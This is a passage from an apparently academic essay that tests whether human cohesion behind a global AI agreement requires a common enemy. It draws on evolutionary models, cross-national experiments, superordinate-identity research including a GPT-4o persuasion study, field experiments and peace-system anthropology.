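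Brewer lists several other ways in which loyalty can become hostility. People may come to see their group's customs as the only moral ones, and then despise outsiders who live differently. This contempt may stay peaceful for a long time, because the groups mostly avoid each other, but it can become violent when they have to live together. Leaders may also stir up distrust to gain power. Finally, Brewer argues that shared goals can make relations worse between groups that need each other's cooperation but don't trust each other, because they become more aware of how easily each could exploit the other. This is the most troubling possibility for anyone who wants a worldwide agreement.

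Favouritism can do harm even without hatred. Greenwald and Pettigrew (2014) argue in *With malice toward none* that more discrimination comes from people helping their own group than from people harming others. A government could damage an AI agreement in this way by giving the benefit of the doubt to its own laboratories but never to foreign ones, even if it did not regard the foreigners as enemies.

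### Whether humanity is too large a group

Brewer's optimal distinctiveness theory also provides one of the better arguments against her own position. In this theory, people have two opposing needs: to belong, which grows stronger when they feel isolated, and to be different, which grows stronger when they feel lost in a group that is too large or too vague. They are most comfortable in groups that satisfy both needs, where they are like the other members and unlike everybody else. Brewer concludes that relatively small and distinctive groups inspire the most loyalty, and that strong identification cannot extend indefinitely to more inclusive groups.

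On this theory, a group of all human beings would attract little loyalty even though it has plenty of contrast groups. Being human distinguishes a person from chimpanzees but not from anyone she is likely to meet. The mild reading of the objection had seemed to fail because people can contrast humanity with animals or machines. With this theory, a defender can reply that a contrast group must be one that people compare themselves with in daily life.

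However, the theory does not require the comparison to be hostile, and its limit on size is less strict than it first appears. Brewer and Michael Silver asked more than two hundred American college students to name the five group memberships most important to them. Brewer prints fifteen of the answers. As her theory would suggest, none of them includes humanity, or even Americans as a whole. But eleven include "women" or "men", groups with billions of members. Unlike humanity, each of these groups has a familiar contrast group of about the same size, and few of the students can have seen that group as an enemy.

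The students also did not treat loyalty as something to divide up. Those who felt more loyal to one of their groups tended to feel more loyal to the others as well. That leaves some room for what Allport called concentric loyalties, in which attachment to a family or a nation sits inside attachment to humankind. Brewer thinks these are possible but hard to achieve, since people must not see the interests of the smaller groups as incompatible. (The common ingroup identity model, a theory about how members of separate groups come to see themselves as one group, is more hopeful.)

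### A model in which altruism needs war

The economists Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, come closest to putting Sumner's idea into mathematics. They asked how natural selection could have produced people who make sacrifices to help their group, and people who are hostile to outsiders even though peaceful exchange would benefit them more. Each trait lowers a person's chances of leaving children. They argue that neither trait would have survived alone, but that the two could have evolved together through war.

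Every person in the model is either altruistic or not, and either parochial (hostile to outsiders) or tolerant, which makes four types. Only parochial altruists fight. Parochial people who are not altruists dislike outsiders but won't risk their lives for the group. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, start with twenty groups of twenty-six people, all tolerant and none altruistic. Each generation then goes through the same steps:

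1. Each group meets another. The meeting is peaceful with a probability equal to the fraction of tolerant people in one group times the fraction in the other. Otherwise it is hostile.
2. In a peaceful meeting, every tolerant person gains a little from each tolerant person on the other side.
3. A hostile meeting turns into war with a probability equal to the difference between the two groups' fractions of fighters. Evenly matched groups therefore rarely fight. If they do go to war, the group with more fighters either wins or draws.
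4. Each fighter on both sides dies with probability 0.14. If one group loses, its survivors die with a probability of 2.5 times the difference in fractions of fighters, and children of the winners take the places of the dead.
5. Within each group, every altruist pays 0.01 to create a benefit of 0.02, which all twenty-six members share. The altruist gets back less than 0.001 of it.
6. People have children in proportion to their payoffs. A quarter of each group then migrates, and a few children mutate at random.

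Suppose 80% of one group and 50% of another are tolerant, while 10% of the first and 40% of the second are fighters. The chance of a peaceful meeting is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of a hostile one is 0.6. A hostile meeting becomes a war with probability equal to the difference in the groups' shares of fighters, which is 0.3, so the overall chance of war is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. If war comes, the second group wins with probability 0.65, and otherwise the war is a draw. If the first group loses, each of its survivors has a 75% chance of being killed. Fighters die in the war, but the children who move into the empty territory come from a group with many fighters and carry its traits.

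Over 50,000 generations, the simulated population spends most of its time near one of two states. In the warlike state, about two-thirds of people are parochial altruists, three-quarters of meetings are hostile, and war kills 3.6% of the population in each generation. One estimate of that death rate for early humans is more than three times as high. In the peaceful state, only 4% of people are parochial altruists and 24% of meetings are hostile. The population can move from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, and it can move back.

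This supports the objection better than Sumner's anecdotes do, because in the model altruism disappears when war does. But Choi and Bowles wanted to isolate the effect of war, so they excluded other ways altruism might have spread. For instance, they fixed the size of groups, so a generous group cannot grow faster than a selfish one unless it conquers another group. The model therefore shows that war could have been enough to make altruism evolve under these conditions, but not that war was necessary.

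Even if the model describes the real past, a trait can persist after the conditions that produced it are gone. Choi and Bowles say that nobody has found the genes their model assumes, and that teaching and experience can redirect or override human parochialism. In the model's peaceful state, most people are selfish and deal with outsiders because they benefit from it. Their groups have little cohesion and often meet peacefully. This is more encouraging for an agreement that rests on mutual advantage than for one that depends on sacrifice.

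### Favouritism in forty-two nations

If favouritism has deep roots, it should appear nearly everywhere, and Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, found that it does. In December 2018 they ran an online experiment with 18,411 people in countries with about 73% of the world's population. Each participant played twelve rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each with a different partner, and never learned what the partners chose. In every round, participants decided how many of their ten units to give away. Each unit given was worth double to the partner, so two players would end up with twenty units each if both gave everything and ten each if both gave nothing.

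In some rounds the partner was a compatriot, in others a foreigner from one of sixteen countries, and in the rest a person whose nationality participants did not know. For half of the rounds, the researchers told participants that their choices would appear online under a pseudonym.

People gave away about 41% of their units on average, and they gave more to compatriots than to the other partners. The difference was *d* = 0.22 overall and was statistically significant in 39 of the 42 nations. It was 0.38 in China, 0.23 in the United States and 0.05 in Peru. Romano and colleagues found no link between the size of the difference and factors such as the rule of law, religion or the prevalence of disease, although they had expected one. People gave more to everyone when their choices were published, but the difference stayed the same.

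This counts against the hope that good institutions will end national favouritism. But the gap is small, and people everywhere gave something to foreigners they would never meet. If hostility caused the gap, players should have given less to foreigners than to partners of unknown nationality, but Romano and colleagues attribute it to a wish to favour compatriots. They also caution that a prisoner's dilemma is a poor tool for studying the wish to do harm, because players could do no worse than withhold gifts. Most participants made hypothetical choices, although paying some of those in Brazil, India and Poland real money made no detectable difference.

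### A boundary or an enemy

Favouritism by definition leaves some people out. The objection depends on a stronger claim, that people will make sacrifices for a group only if it has an enemy. Halevy's players made sacrifices for teammates while avoiding the option that would have hurt the other side, and participants in forty-two nations gave to compatriots with no visible enemy. These results make the enemy version of premise 2 hard to defend as a general rule about people.

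The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that a rival group can increase people's sacrifices for their own group. Weisel and Böhm report that players in the older game, where every contribution also hurts a rival team, sometimes contribute considerably more than players in an equivalent game with only one group. But players with no rival team still contribute something, so a rival seems to increase people's willingness to contribute rather than create it.

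Loyalty also may not have to come before people cooperate. De Dreu and colleagues (2023) argue that identification with a group and commitment to it are more likely to result from cooperation than to cause it. If so, people who begin to cooperate for selfish reasons may become loyal later, and premise 1 is wrong that the parties to an agreement must already be cohesive.

None of these experimenters could study people without outgroups, because every participant already lived in a world full of them. Someone who believes loyalty depends on an outgroup can argue that the players brought their loyalty from that world, and a one-hour game cannot disprove this.

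## How a wider shared identity forms and where it fails

One way round this problem is to merge two groups that treat each other as outsiders and see whether the merged group needs a new outsider. Psychologists have been doing this since the 1940s, in laboratories and summer camps and more recently in football leagues. They call the wider membership that both groups can share a superordinate identity, and "human being" would be the widest one available to people. Many of the merged groups had an opponent, even in studies that were not about opponents, so each study is worth checking for one.

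### The common ingroup identity model

The American psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio developed the best-known theory of such mergers, the common ingroup identity model. It builds on Brewer's view that bias mostly consists of favouring insiders. If that is right, people don't have to give up their favouritism in order to treat outsiders well. They only have to start counting the outsiders as insiders. Dovidio, Gaertner and colleagues, in *Recategorization and Prosocial Behavior*, describe a process that goes roughly like this:

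1. Something draws attention to a membership that both groups already share, such as a school or a nation, or gives them a common goal or a common fate.
2. People stop picturing "us" and "them" and picture a single "us".
3. They extend to the former outsiders the goodwill they already had for insiders, so they like them more and are readier to help them.

An enemy could start this process, since it gives both groups a common fate, but the model doesn't require one.

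Gaertner, Mann and colleagues (1989), in *Reducing Intergroup Bias*, ran one of the founding experiments with 360 students at the University of Delaware, six to a session. Each session began with two groups of three in separate rooms. The members of each trio imagined that their plane had crashed in the woods of northern Minnesota in January. They ranked ten salvaged items, including a gun, a newspaper and a can of shortening, by their importance for survival, and they chose a name for their group. The experimenters then brought the trios together in one of three ways:

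| | One group | Two groups | Separate individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seating | Members of the two trios alternate around one table | Each trio has its own side of the table | Six separate tables |
| Names | One new name for all six | The trios keep their names | Each person picks a nickname |
| Task | Agree on a single ranking | Explain the trio's ranking to the other trio | Explain one's own ranking to the other five |
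| To qualify for a $10 lottery | Beat another group of six | Beat the other trio | Beat the other five people |

Afterwards, 72% of the students in the one-group arrangement said the six of them had felt like one group, compared with 19% in the two-group arrangement. Students in the one-group arrangement also favoured their original trio less, mainly because they liked the former outsiders more. The separate-individuals arrangement reduced bias too, but mainly because students liked their former teammates less.

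The last row of the table matters for the objection because the students in the one-group arrangement were competing against another group of six, supposedly meeting elsewhere on campus. To unify them further, the experimenters told them that they had won. So a classic demonstration that outsiders can become insiders included an outside rival. Gaertner and colleagues changed the seating, names, task and prize together to make the effect strong, not to find out which change mattered most, so the experiment can't show whether the merger would have worked without the rival.

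A later experiment measured help instead of liking. The experimenters first divided the participants into "overestimators" and "underestimators", as Tajfel had, and then either merged the two groups or kept them apart. Each participant heard a recording of a woman who was too ill to finish an important project, and could offer to put up posters to recruit people for it. Dovidio and colleagues report the average number of posters:

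| | Woman from own original group | Woman from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Groups kept apart | 4.83 | 2.25 |
| Groups merged | 3.08 | 3.92 |

The merger got rid of the favouritism. But if equal numbers of participants heard each recording, the average was 3.54 posters with the groups apart and 3.50 with the groups merged. People spread their help more evenly without giving more. That would still be useful in an AI agreement if it stopped governments from being lenient with their own laboratories. Premise 1 of the objection requires more, though: the parties must be willing to make sacrifices for the whole group.

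Two other experiments that Dovidio and colleagues describe come closer to testing that. In one, by Arjaan Wit and Norbert Kerr, six people could contribute to a fund that benefited all six. They gave the most when the experimenter had described them as one group of six, and the least when their membership in a group of three was emphasized. In the other, Roderick Kramer and Brewer reminded some participants that they all lived in the same city, and reminded others that half of them were students and half were not. When a shared resource ran short, those reminded of their shared city did more to conserve it. Neither experiment, as Dovidio and colleagues describe it, set the merged group against another group, yet people still made small sacrifices for it.

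### Keeping the narrower identity

Gaertner and Dovidio later added a second kind of merger to the model, because people often resist giving up a group that matters to them. In a dual identity, a person takes on the wider identity and keeps the narrower one, like someone who thinks of herself as both Black and American. Any worldwide identity would presumably have to be a dual identity, since few people would give up their national or religious identity for it.

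A field experiment outside a football stadium shows how a shared identity can work while another difference remains visible. Before a game between the University of Delaware and a nearby rival, Black and White interviewers, each wearing one of the two universities' hats, asked arriving fans whether they would answer questions about food. White fans agreed 59% of the time when a Black interviewer wore their own university's hat, but only 36% of the time when the interviewer wore the rival's. For White interviewers the figures were 44% and 37%, not a significant difference. Wearing the fans' own university's hat made White fans more willing to help Black interviewers, but the rival was also very obvious, because the fans were about to watch the two universities play.

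Dovidio and colleagues found that members of majority groups tend to prefer a single common identity, while minority members tend to prefer a dual one. This makes sense, since the majority usually has to change less when everyone adopts a single identity.

### Robbers Cave and the use of shared goals

In 1954, Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took twenty-two boys, about eleven years old, to a summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. The boys were strangers from similar white, middle-class, Protestant families. Sherif divided them into two groups, which named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles, and kept them apart for about a week. He then announced a tournament of baseball, tug-of-war and other contests, with medals and pocket knives for the winners. The groups were soon burning each other's flags and raiding each other's cabins.

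Sherif first tried simple contact. The groups ate and watched films together, but they threw food at each other during meals. He then gave them what he called superordinate goals, which both groups wanted and neither could reach alone. The camp's water supply failed, and the boys searched the pipeline for the fault. They pooled their money to rent *Treasure Island*. When a truck that was supposed to fetch food would not start, they pulled it with the rope from their tug-of-war. Hostility declined gradually over several such episodes. By the end, Eagles made up about 36% of the Rattlers' chosen friends, up from about 6%, and Rattlers made up about 23% of the Eagles' chosen friends, up from about 8%. Most of the boys asked to go home on the same bus.

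Sherif had already tried the remedy the objection would recommend. At a camp in Connecticut in 1949, he brought two hostile groups together by arranging a softball game against a team from outside the camp. By his account this worked in the short run, but he decided against using a common enemy in 1954 because uniting some groups against others only moves the conflict to a larger scale. If he was right about both camps, either a common enemy or a shared goal can reconcile two groups, which premise 2 denies.

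Robbers Cave supports only cautious conclusions. It involved twenty-two boys and no control group, so nobody knows how friendly the Rattlers and Eagles would have become if the staff had ended the tournament and waited. The psychologist Michael Billig argued in 1976 that the camp contained three groups, counting the staff, who had power over both sets of boys and arranged their quarrel as well as their reconciliation. Gina Perry's book *The Lost Boys* (2018) describes another camp, in 1953, where Sherif had let the boys make friends before he divided them. The staff staged provocations, but the boys worked out who was behind them and would not fight, and Sherif ended the experiment. In a British study from 1983, Andrew Tyerman and Christopher Spencer watched patrols of scouts who already knew each other compete at their annual camp. The competition did not turn the patrols into enemies.

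These criticisms weaken Sherif's account of how hostility begins more than his account of how it ends. The 1953 boys and the British scouts also had rivals but did not come to hate them. However, while working on one of their shared goals, the boys at Robbers Cave did have a common enemy of sorts for an hour or so. When the water failed, the staff blamed vandals, and the boys then found a sack stuffed into an outlet. They had nobody to blame for the price of the film or for the truck.

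The goals Sherif set for the boys were also easier to share than a limit on AI would be. Neither group could move the truck alone, so each had a reason to pull as long as the other did, as in a stag hunt. The boys never faced the harder problem of a prisoner's dilemma, in which one group could have gained by secretly letting go of the rope.

### Whose version of the whole

A shared identity can also make relations worse. In 1999, the psychologists Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel proposed an explanation called the ingroup projection model. People often compare two groups by the standards of a wider category that includes both, but each group tends to picture that category as like itself. A primary-school teacher may think of a good teacher as someone patient with small children, while a secondary-school teacher thinks of someone who knows physics. Each then sees the other as a poor example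 of a teacher. In 2004, Sven Waldzus, Mummendey and colleagues found this pattern among teachers in Germany and among motorcyclists who rode different kinds of bike. Each group considered itself more typical of the wider category than the other group thought it was.

If the two kinds of teacher had thought they had nothing in common, neither would have had this reason to look down on the other. Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026), in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, apply the same reasoning to nations. A majority that decides what a typical American is like can look down on Americans who don't fit that description.

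This is a better mechanism for the objection than Freud's store of aggression, because it requires only that people habitually take themselves as typical. A declaration about AI in the name of "human values" could easily run into this problem. If its drafters picture a typical human being as someone who shares their views on religion and the family, billions of people will look like substandard humans, and those people will notice. But the model doesn't support the claim that an enemy would help. People can take themselves as the standard for a nation at war just as easily as for one at peace, and then treat their neighbours as bad patriots.

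Mummendey and Wenzel also thought the problem was avoidable. If people's picture of the wider group is vague or includes many kinds of member, no subgroup can easily claim to be the standard. This is another advantage of agreeing on a rule without trying to make people's values converge, because people can agree on a rule about inspectors without a picture of the typical human being.

An experiment at Colgate University shows how a majority can prefer a shared identity that leaves out the minority's own. White students watched a videotaped interview with a Black student, who was working for the researchers and made a good impression in every version. Asked at the end how he saw himself, he said that he was primarily a Colgate student, a Black person, a Black Colgate student or a unique individual, depending on the version. According to Dovidio and colleagues, viewers who heard "a Colgate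 student" expressed the least prejudice against Black people in general and volunteered the most hours to a Black student organisation. Prejudice was no lower after "a Black Colgate student" than after "a Black person", and if anything a little higher, although the dual identity included the Colgate identity that viewers shared with him.

A common identity can have drawbacks even when people respond to it warmly. Jeboda and colleagues cite work by Tamar Saguy and others on the "irony of harmony", in which members of an advantaged group who feel that everyone is on the same side may like the disadvantaged group more but be less motivated to address its disadvantages. A country with no advanced chips might reasonably worry that talk of common humanity will have this effect on a country with many of them.

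### Women in opposing parties

A clear example of a shared identity backfiring comes from American politics. In *When Common Identities Decrease Trust*, Klar (2019) asked 3,000 American women how well the word "feminist" described them, from 1 (extremely well) to 5 (not at all). Democratic women averaged 2.47 and Republican women 3.8. The women also estimated how typical women in each party would answer, and their estimates were very accurate.

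Klar then had women read about a fictional woman or man, from their own party or the other one, who supported a cause that either did or didn't draw attention to gender. When the cause didn't, the women judged a woman and a man from the other party about equally. When it did, they judged the woman more harshly than the man, so a reminder of what the women had in common increased their distrust.

These women understood each other well and knew they disagreed about what being a woman meant, so correcting misunderstandings probably wouldn't solve the problem. The example also counts somewhat against the mild reading of premise 2, since having men to contrast themselves with did not unite Democratic and Republican women. However, the women were judging an invented person in a survey, and people who distrust each other may still sign the same petition if they both support its demands.

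### Reminding Americans that they are Americans

American identity is, or at least was, less disputed than feminism. Levendusky (2017), in *Americans, not partisans*, tested whether reminding people of their national identity would reduce affective polarization, the dislike and distrust between supporters of opposing parties. In one version, he asked people to describe why they were proud to be Americans. In the first of three experiments, the reminder made people about 5 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale. They also said more good things about the other party, but not fewer bad ones. The other two experiments used weaker reminders and found smaller increases in warmth.

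Levendusky then looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. Interview dates in a large survey from the summer of 2008 were assigned at random, so he could compare people interviewed near the Fourth of July with people interviewed at other times. Those interviewed near the holiday were 1.72 to 3.63 points warmer towards the other party's presidential candidate, depending on how he defined "near".

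The holiday result has not held up well. Brandt and Turner-Zwinkels (2020), in *No Additional Evidence that Proximity to the July 4th Holiday Affects Affective Polarization*, asked the same Americans every two weeks through the summer of 2019 how willing they were to be friends with members of the other party. They detected no change around the holiday among the 363 people they analysed. At the usual threshold for significance, their study had an 84% chance of detecting an effect as large as Levendusky's largest, but only a 29% chance of detecting one as small as his smallest. A large effect in 2019 is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. Brandt and Turner-Zwinkels also point out that the holiday may have changed. Both presidential candidates in 2008 talked about working across party lines, whereas in 2019 Donald Trump marked the day with a military-style parade that many people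 found divisive.

In *An Online experiment during the 2020 US–Iran crisis*, Jahani, Gallagher and colleagues (2022) gave some participants an article about Fourth of July celebrations and others one about ancient drawings. Participants could then revise a guess after seeing one supposedly from a member of the other party. Democrats who had read about the holiday moved no closer to the supposed Republican's guess than those who had read about the drawings.

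The underlying idea has done better than the holiday. Voelkel, Stagnaro and Chu, in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, compared 25 short interventions on 32,059 American partisans in a single experiment. One was a text saying that Democrats and Republicans share a national identity that involves supporting democracy and rejecting violence. It was among the four most effective at reducing partisan animosity. The average intervention reduced animosity by 5.0 points out of 100 and the best by 10.5. (Levendusky was one of the many co-authors, and Grossmann (2024), in *Can American identity reduce partisan animosity?*, introduces him as still holding that such reminders improve people's views of the other party.)

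The same megastudy allows a rough comparison between mergers with and without an opponent. Two of the most effective interventions were texts. One was about national identity and, as the researchers summarise it, named no enemy. The other described an "exhausted majority" of Americans who reject polarization, and it blamed the news media for creating polarization to attract an audience. A video that presented the very rich as the common enemy of most Democrats and Republicans was among the least effective. An opponent was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a strong effect. This comparison is only suggestive, because the interventions differed in many other ways and Americans who read about their nation can easily think of foreign rivals. It is also a bit worrying that 23 of the 25 interventions reduced animosity, since some participants may simply have given the answers they thought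 were expected after a friendly message.

### A chatbot that argues for a wider "we"

Jeboda and colleagues tried to do the merging by conversation. They recruited 851 White, non-Latin American adults in the United States and analysed the 658 who passed their attention checks. Each exchanged five rounds of messages with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, about immigrants from Latin America. The researchers instructed the model to argue for one of three views, or to change the subject to technology:

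- a common identity, in which immigrants and other residents belong to one American "we";
- a dual identity, in which immigrants are both Latin American and American, and both parts matter;
- separate identities, in which the two groups have different values and may not be compatible.

Compared with people who had talked about technology, those who heard the case for a common identity (*d* = 0.32) or a dual identity (*d* = 0.29) were less inclined to see immigrants as a separate group. The dual-identity conversations also made people more likely to see immigrants as both Latin American and American (*d* = 0.39). But no conversation made people more likely to see everyone as one group, even when it was designed to. Conversations arguing for separate identities changed none of these measures.

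The effects on helping were weaker still. People in the common-identity condition rated their willingness to act on behalf of immigrants (for instance, by signing a petition) at 3.85 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.45 for those who had discussed technology. That comparison was significant, but the overall test across the four conditions was not. The only measure of actual behaviour was whether people left an email address to hear from organisations that help immigrants. Hardly anyone did, and the conversations made no significant difference. The researchers took all these measures in the same session, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted even a day.

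When Jeboda and colleagues asked participants what the chatbot had mainly talked about, 65% of those in the common-identity condition picked the wrong answer, nearly half of them because they thought it had argued for dual identities. Independent readers confirmed that the chatbot had almost always argued for what it was supposed to. The researchers then relaxed their preregistered exclusion rule to avoid losing most of the participants in that condition. Under the original rule, the link between seeing immigrants as less separate and being willing to act was no longer significant. The wrong answers may be informative, because many people apparently take "we are all Americans" to mean that immigrants can be Americans too, which is a dual identity.

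The chatbot had no outside enemy to offer. It appealed to a shared place, shared problems and a shared future, and with these it loosened a boundary between groups but hardly changed what people did. A defender of the objection could say that this is what happens when an appeal to unity has no enemy in it. That may be so, but there was no version with an enemy to compare it with, and arguments for division were just as ineffective at changing behaviour. (In this experiment AI was only the persuader. Other researchers have used the same model to ask whether robots can serve as the outgroup.)

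### Mixed football teams in Iraq

The field studies are better tests of whether a merger lasts, because they followed people for longer and mostly recorded what they did. In an experiment published in 2020, the political scientist Salma Mousa organised football leagues in northern Iraq for Christians whom Islamic State (ISIS) had driven from their homes. Every team was Christian at the start and agreed to take a few extra players. Mousa randomly assigned each team either Christian or Muslim newcomers, and each team then played together for about two months.

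Christians with Muslim teammates were 26 percentage points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship prize. Six months after the league ended, they were 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims. Both effects are very large, and training together takes far more commitment than answering a survey. But the change was mostly limited to the sport. Players from mixed teams were not clearly more likely to visit a restaurant in Mosul, a mainly Muslim city, or to attend a mixed social event, and their opinions of Muslims in general did not consistently improve.

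Each team in this study had opponents every week, and ISIS, which had also driven many Muslims out of their homes, was an obvious common enemy. Neither can explain the difference between the mixed and all-Christian teams, because the all-Christian teams had the same opponents and the same history with ISIS. The difference came from having Muslim teammates. Teammates may still have this effect only when there is somebody to beat, and a football league is poorly suited to testing that because every team in it has opponents.

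For a worldwide agreement, the failure to generalise is probably the more important result. Inspectors and engineers from rival countries who work together for years might come to trust each other, while their governments and publics trust each other no more than before.

### National victories in Africa

Most citizens of a country will never play on a team together, but they can watch their national team. Emilio Depetris-Chauvin, Ruben Durante and Filipe Campante (2020) combined surveys from sub-Saharan Africa with the results of more than seventy official matches between national football teams from 2000 to 2015. Some interviews happened to take place just before a match and others just after, so the researchers could compare the two groups within the same country.

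In the days after their national football team won an important match, people were roughly a third less likely to identify more strongly with their ethnic group than with their nation, and more likely to trust members of other ethnic groups. There is also evidence of a longer effect. Countries that barely qualified for the Africa Cup of Nations had significantly less violent conflict over the next six months than countries that barely missed it. Since chance largely decides which teams narrowly qualify and which narrowly miss, this is fairly good evidence that football caused the difference.

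People became more united as a nation after their football team beat another country's, and this seems to be because everyone in the country could share the success, not because they had a rival. A victory does require a rival, which appears to support the objection, but the losing country had one too, and the researchers found that defeats had no effect on ethnic identification or trust. If the presence of a rival were what united people, both countries should have become more united.

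The objection still has some force, because success in football means beating someone. Humanity has had successes with no human loser, such as the eradication of smallpox, but they don't provide a comparable natural experiment, with seventy repetitions and a survey team in the field each time.

### Building a nation over decades

Governments have also tried to create wider identities. In a 2004 study, the economist Edward Miguel compared Kenya and Tanzania, neighbouring countries that had taken different approaches. After independence, Tanzania's first president, Julius Nyerere, promoted Swahili as a national language, had schools teach a common Tanzanian identity and abolished the position of tribal chief. Kenya's leaders did much less of this and often favoured their own ethnic groups. Miguel chose two rural districts, Busia in Kenya and Meatu in Tanzania, with similar geography and a similar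 mix of peoples.

He then looked at how much money local people raised for their primary schools, where some families' contributions partly benefit others. In the Kenyan district, communities with an average level of ethnic diversity raised about 25% less per pupil than communities with only one ethnic group. In the Tanzanian district, diversity made no significant difference. The data come from more than thirty years after independence, so whatever produced the difference was durable. Unlike most of the evidence so far, they measure cohesion directly, because they record what villagers paid.

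But Miguel compared only one district from each country, and Kenya and Tanzania differ in many other ways, so it is hard to be sure that nation-building was the cause. The comparison also doesn't show whether Tanzanians needed an enemy to unite them. Tanzania fought a war against Idi Amin's Uganda in 1978 and 1979, which might have brought its people together. Kenya had fought Somali separatists in the 1960s, however, and ethnically diverse areas of Busia, the Kenyan district, still raised less money for their schools.

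A study of Indonesia deals with this difficulty better because it compares villages within one country. Between 1979 and 1988, the Indonesian government moved about two million people, mostly from the crowded islands of Java and Bali, to new villages on the outer islands. Officials filled the villages in a hurry, so the ethnic mix varied greatly between villages for reasons that had little to do with the settlers' preferences. Samuel Bazzi, Arya Gaduh, Alexander Rothenberg and Maisy Wong (2019) studied these villages one to two decades later. They used signs of national identity that are hard to fake for a survey, such as whether families spoke Indonesian at home instead of an ethnic language and whether people married across ethnic lines.

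All the villages belonged to the same nation and had the same foreign rivals, so an outside enemy cannot explain why some became more Indonesian than others, but the mix of groups in each village could. People in villages with many small groups were more likely to adopt the national language and to intermarry than people in villages with a few large ones. Bazzi and colleagues argue that members of a small group have to deal with outsiders every day and need a common language for it, while members of a large group can keep to themselves and tend to see the other large group as a competitor. If something similar holds between countries, a shared identity may depend more on the number of major AI powers than on whether humanity has an enemy, and having only two would make that identity harder to form.

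## Groups that hold together without an enemy

Some neighbouring societies do not make war on one another. *Societies within peace systems avoid war and build positive intergroup relationships* (Fry, Souillac and colleagues, 2021) calls a cluster of such societies a peace system. A peace system would refute premise 2 if it also had no enemy outside the cluster and its members made real sacrifices for one another.

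### What peace systems have in common

Fry and colleagues searched the anthropological and historical literature and found sixteen well-documented peace systems, ranging from foragers in Labrador to the Nordic countries. For comparison, they drew thirty-three societies at random from a standard list of 186 cultures, leaving out any known peace system, and kept the thirty for which they could get good sources in English. They then read the sources on all forty-six cases and scored each case from 1 (none) to 4 (strong or many) on eight features that they expected to promote peace. The average scores were:

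| Feature | Peace systems | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Non-warring values and norms | 3.67 | 2.84 |
| A common identity above the local ones | 3.06 | 2.25 |
| Leaders who promote peace | 3.05 | 2.61 |
| Ties through trade, marriage, politics and history | 3.03 | 2.49 |
| Interdependence | 3.01 | 2.33 |
| Peaceful myths, rituals and symbols | 2.99 | 2.50 |
| Shared institutions | 2.91 | 2.47 |
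| Peaceful ways of settling conflicts | 2.78 | 2.55 |

The first six differences are statistically significant and the last two are not. Fry and colleagues also used machine learning to rank thirteen more specific features by how well they separated the two groups. Non-warring norms ranked first by a wide margin. This is less informative than it sounds, because anthropologists will nearly always conclude that a society that never fights its neighbours has norms against fighting them.

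Common identity came only tenth in that ranking. In the cases whose history Fry and colleagues could trace, it also seemed to develop gradually after the peace had begun. For example, a common Italian identity took time to emerge after unification, and Americans at the time of the Constitutional Convention still thought of themselves first as Virginians or New Yorkers. This is a problem for premise 1, which says an agreement lasts only if its parties are cohesive, because these agreements lasted for some time before much of a common identity existed.

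The study is less helpful on premise 2, because a peace system can have outside enemies. The United States since 1865 counts as a peace system because its states have not fought each other, although it has fought many foreign countries. Fry and colleagues think that outside threats often helped to create peace systems. They cite Italian fear of Austria and foreign threats to Switzerland. They also quote George Washington, who thought that Georgia, with powerful Indian tribes behind it and the Spanish on its flank, would have to be wicked or insane not to want a strong general government. Georgia was one of the first states to ratify the Constitution.

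The study of peace systems did not score its cases for outside enemies. The closest measure is how much the societies depended on each other for security, which averaged 2.84 in peace systems and 2.32 in the comparison group. Sumner would have expected this difference. But the scores for peace systems have a standard deviation of 1.36, close to the maximum of about 1.5 possible with that average, so most of them must be near one end of the scale or the other. Judging from the average and spread, about eight of the sixteen peace systems scored near "strong" and about five near "none". So in roughly a third of the systems, the societies seem to have kept the peace without needing each other much for protection. They may still have had outside enemies, but if so, each society apparently dealt with them by itself.

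### Three peace systems and their outsiders

Ten tribes live in the Upper Xingu basin in Brazil and speak languages from four different groups. Thomas Gregor, the anthropologist who first called them a peace system, thought that trade, intermarriage, joint ceremonies and a strong belief that aggression is immoral kept the peace among them. But other peoples of the region raided them during the twentieth century, and the Xingu villagers contrast themselves with "wild Indians", whom they regard as violent. It is probably too late to find out whether outsiders mattered more as a contrast or as an enemy, because the system was already working when the first ethnographers arrived.

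The Iroquois Confederacy fits Sumner's theory better. Its five original tribes had long fought each other, and according to Transcend's *Peaceful Societies Are Not Utopian Fantasy* (2021), they feared both one another and societies further afield. They then set up a council of chiefs that decided by consensus, and began to describe themselves as five families in one longhouse. By Fry and colleagues' count, the peace among them lasted more than 300 years. But in the middle of the seventeenth century, the Iroquois destroyed or scattered the Huron and several other neighbouring peoples.

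The Iroquois kept peace among themselves and fought outsiders, much as Sumner described, but their later history fits his account less well. During the American Revolution, most of the Iroquois fought for the British, while most of the Oneida, a member nation, sided with the Americans. In 1777, Iroquois warriors fought on both sides of one battle. The war split the confederacy, although on Sumner's account a major war with outsiders should have united its members.

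The Nordic countries have not fought each other since 1815. Norway left its union with Sweden peacefully in 1905, and Finland and Sweden settled a dispute over the Åland Islands through mediation. These countries have had enemies in that time but did not reliably unite against them. Sweden left Denmark to fight Prussia and Austria alone in 1864. It sent weapons and volunteers to Finland after the Soviet invasion of 1939 but did not enter the war, and it stayed neutral when Germany occupied Denmark and Norway in 1940. Talks on a Scandinavian defence union failed in 1949.

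This cohesion is rather weak by the standard of premise 1, since the Nordic countries repeatedly declined to make large sacrifices for each other, but the peace held. A defender of the premise can reply that none of them had much to gain from a war with its neighbours, so keeping the peace was more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. That is probably true for most of the period. The best example of a country giving something up is the Åland dispute, because the islands went to Finland although most of their inhabitants wanted to join Sweden. Even there, Sweden would probably have lost more in a war than the islands were worth.

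None of the three is a clear counterexample to premise 2, because each had outsiders who were dangerous at some point. A group of all humans would have no such neighbours, so more direct evidence comes from people who already feel they belong to such a group.

### Measuring identification with humanity

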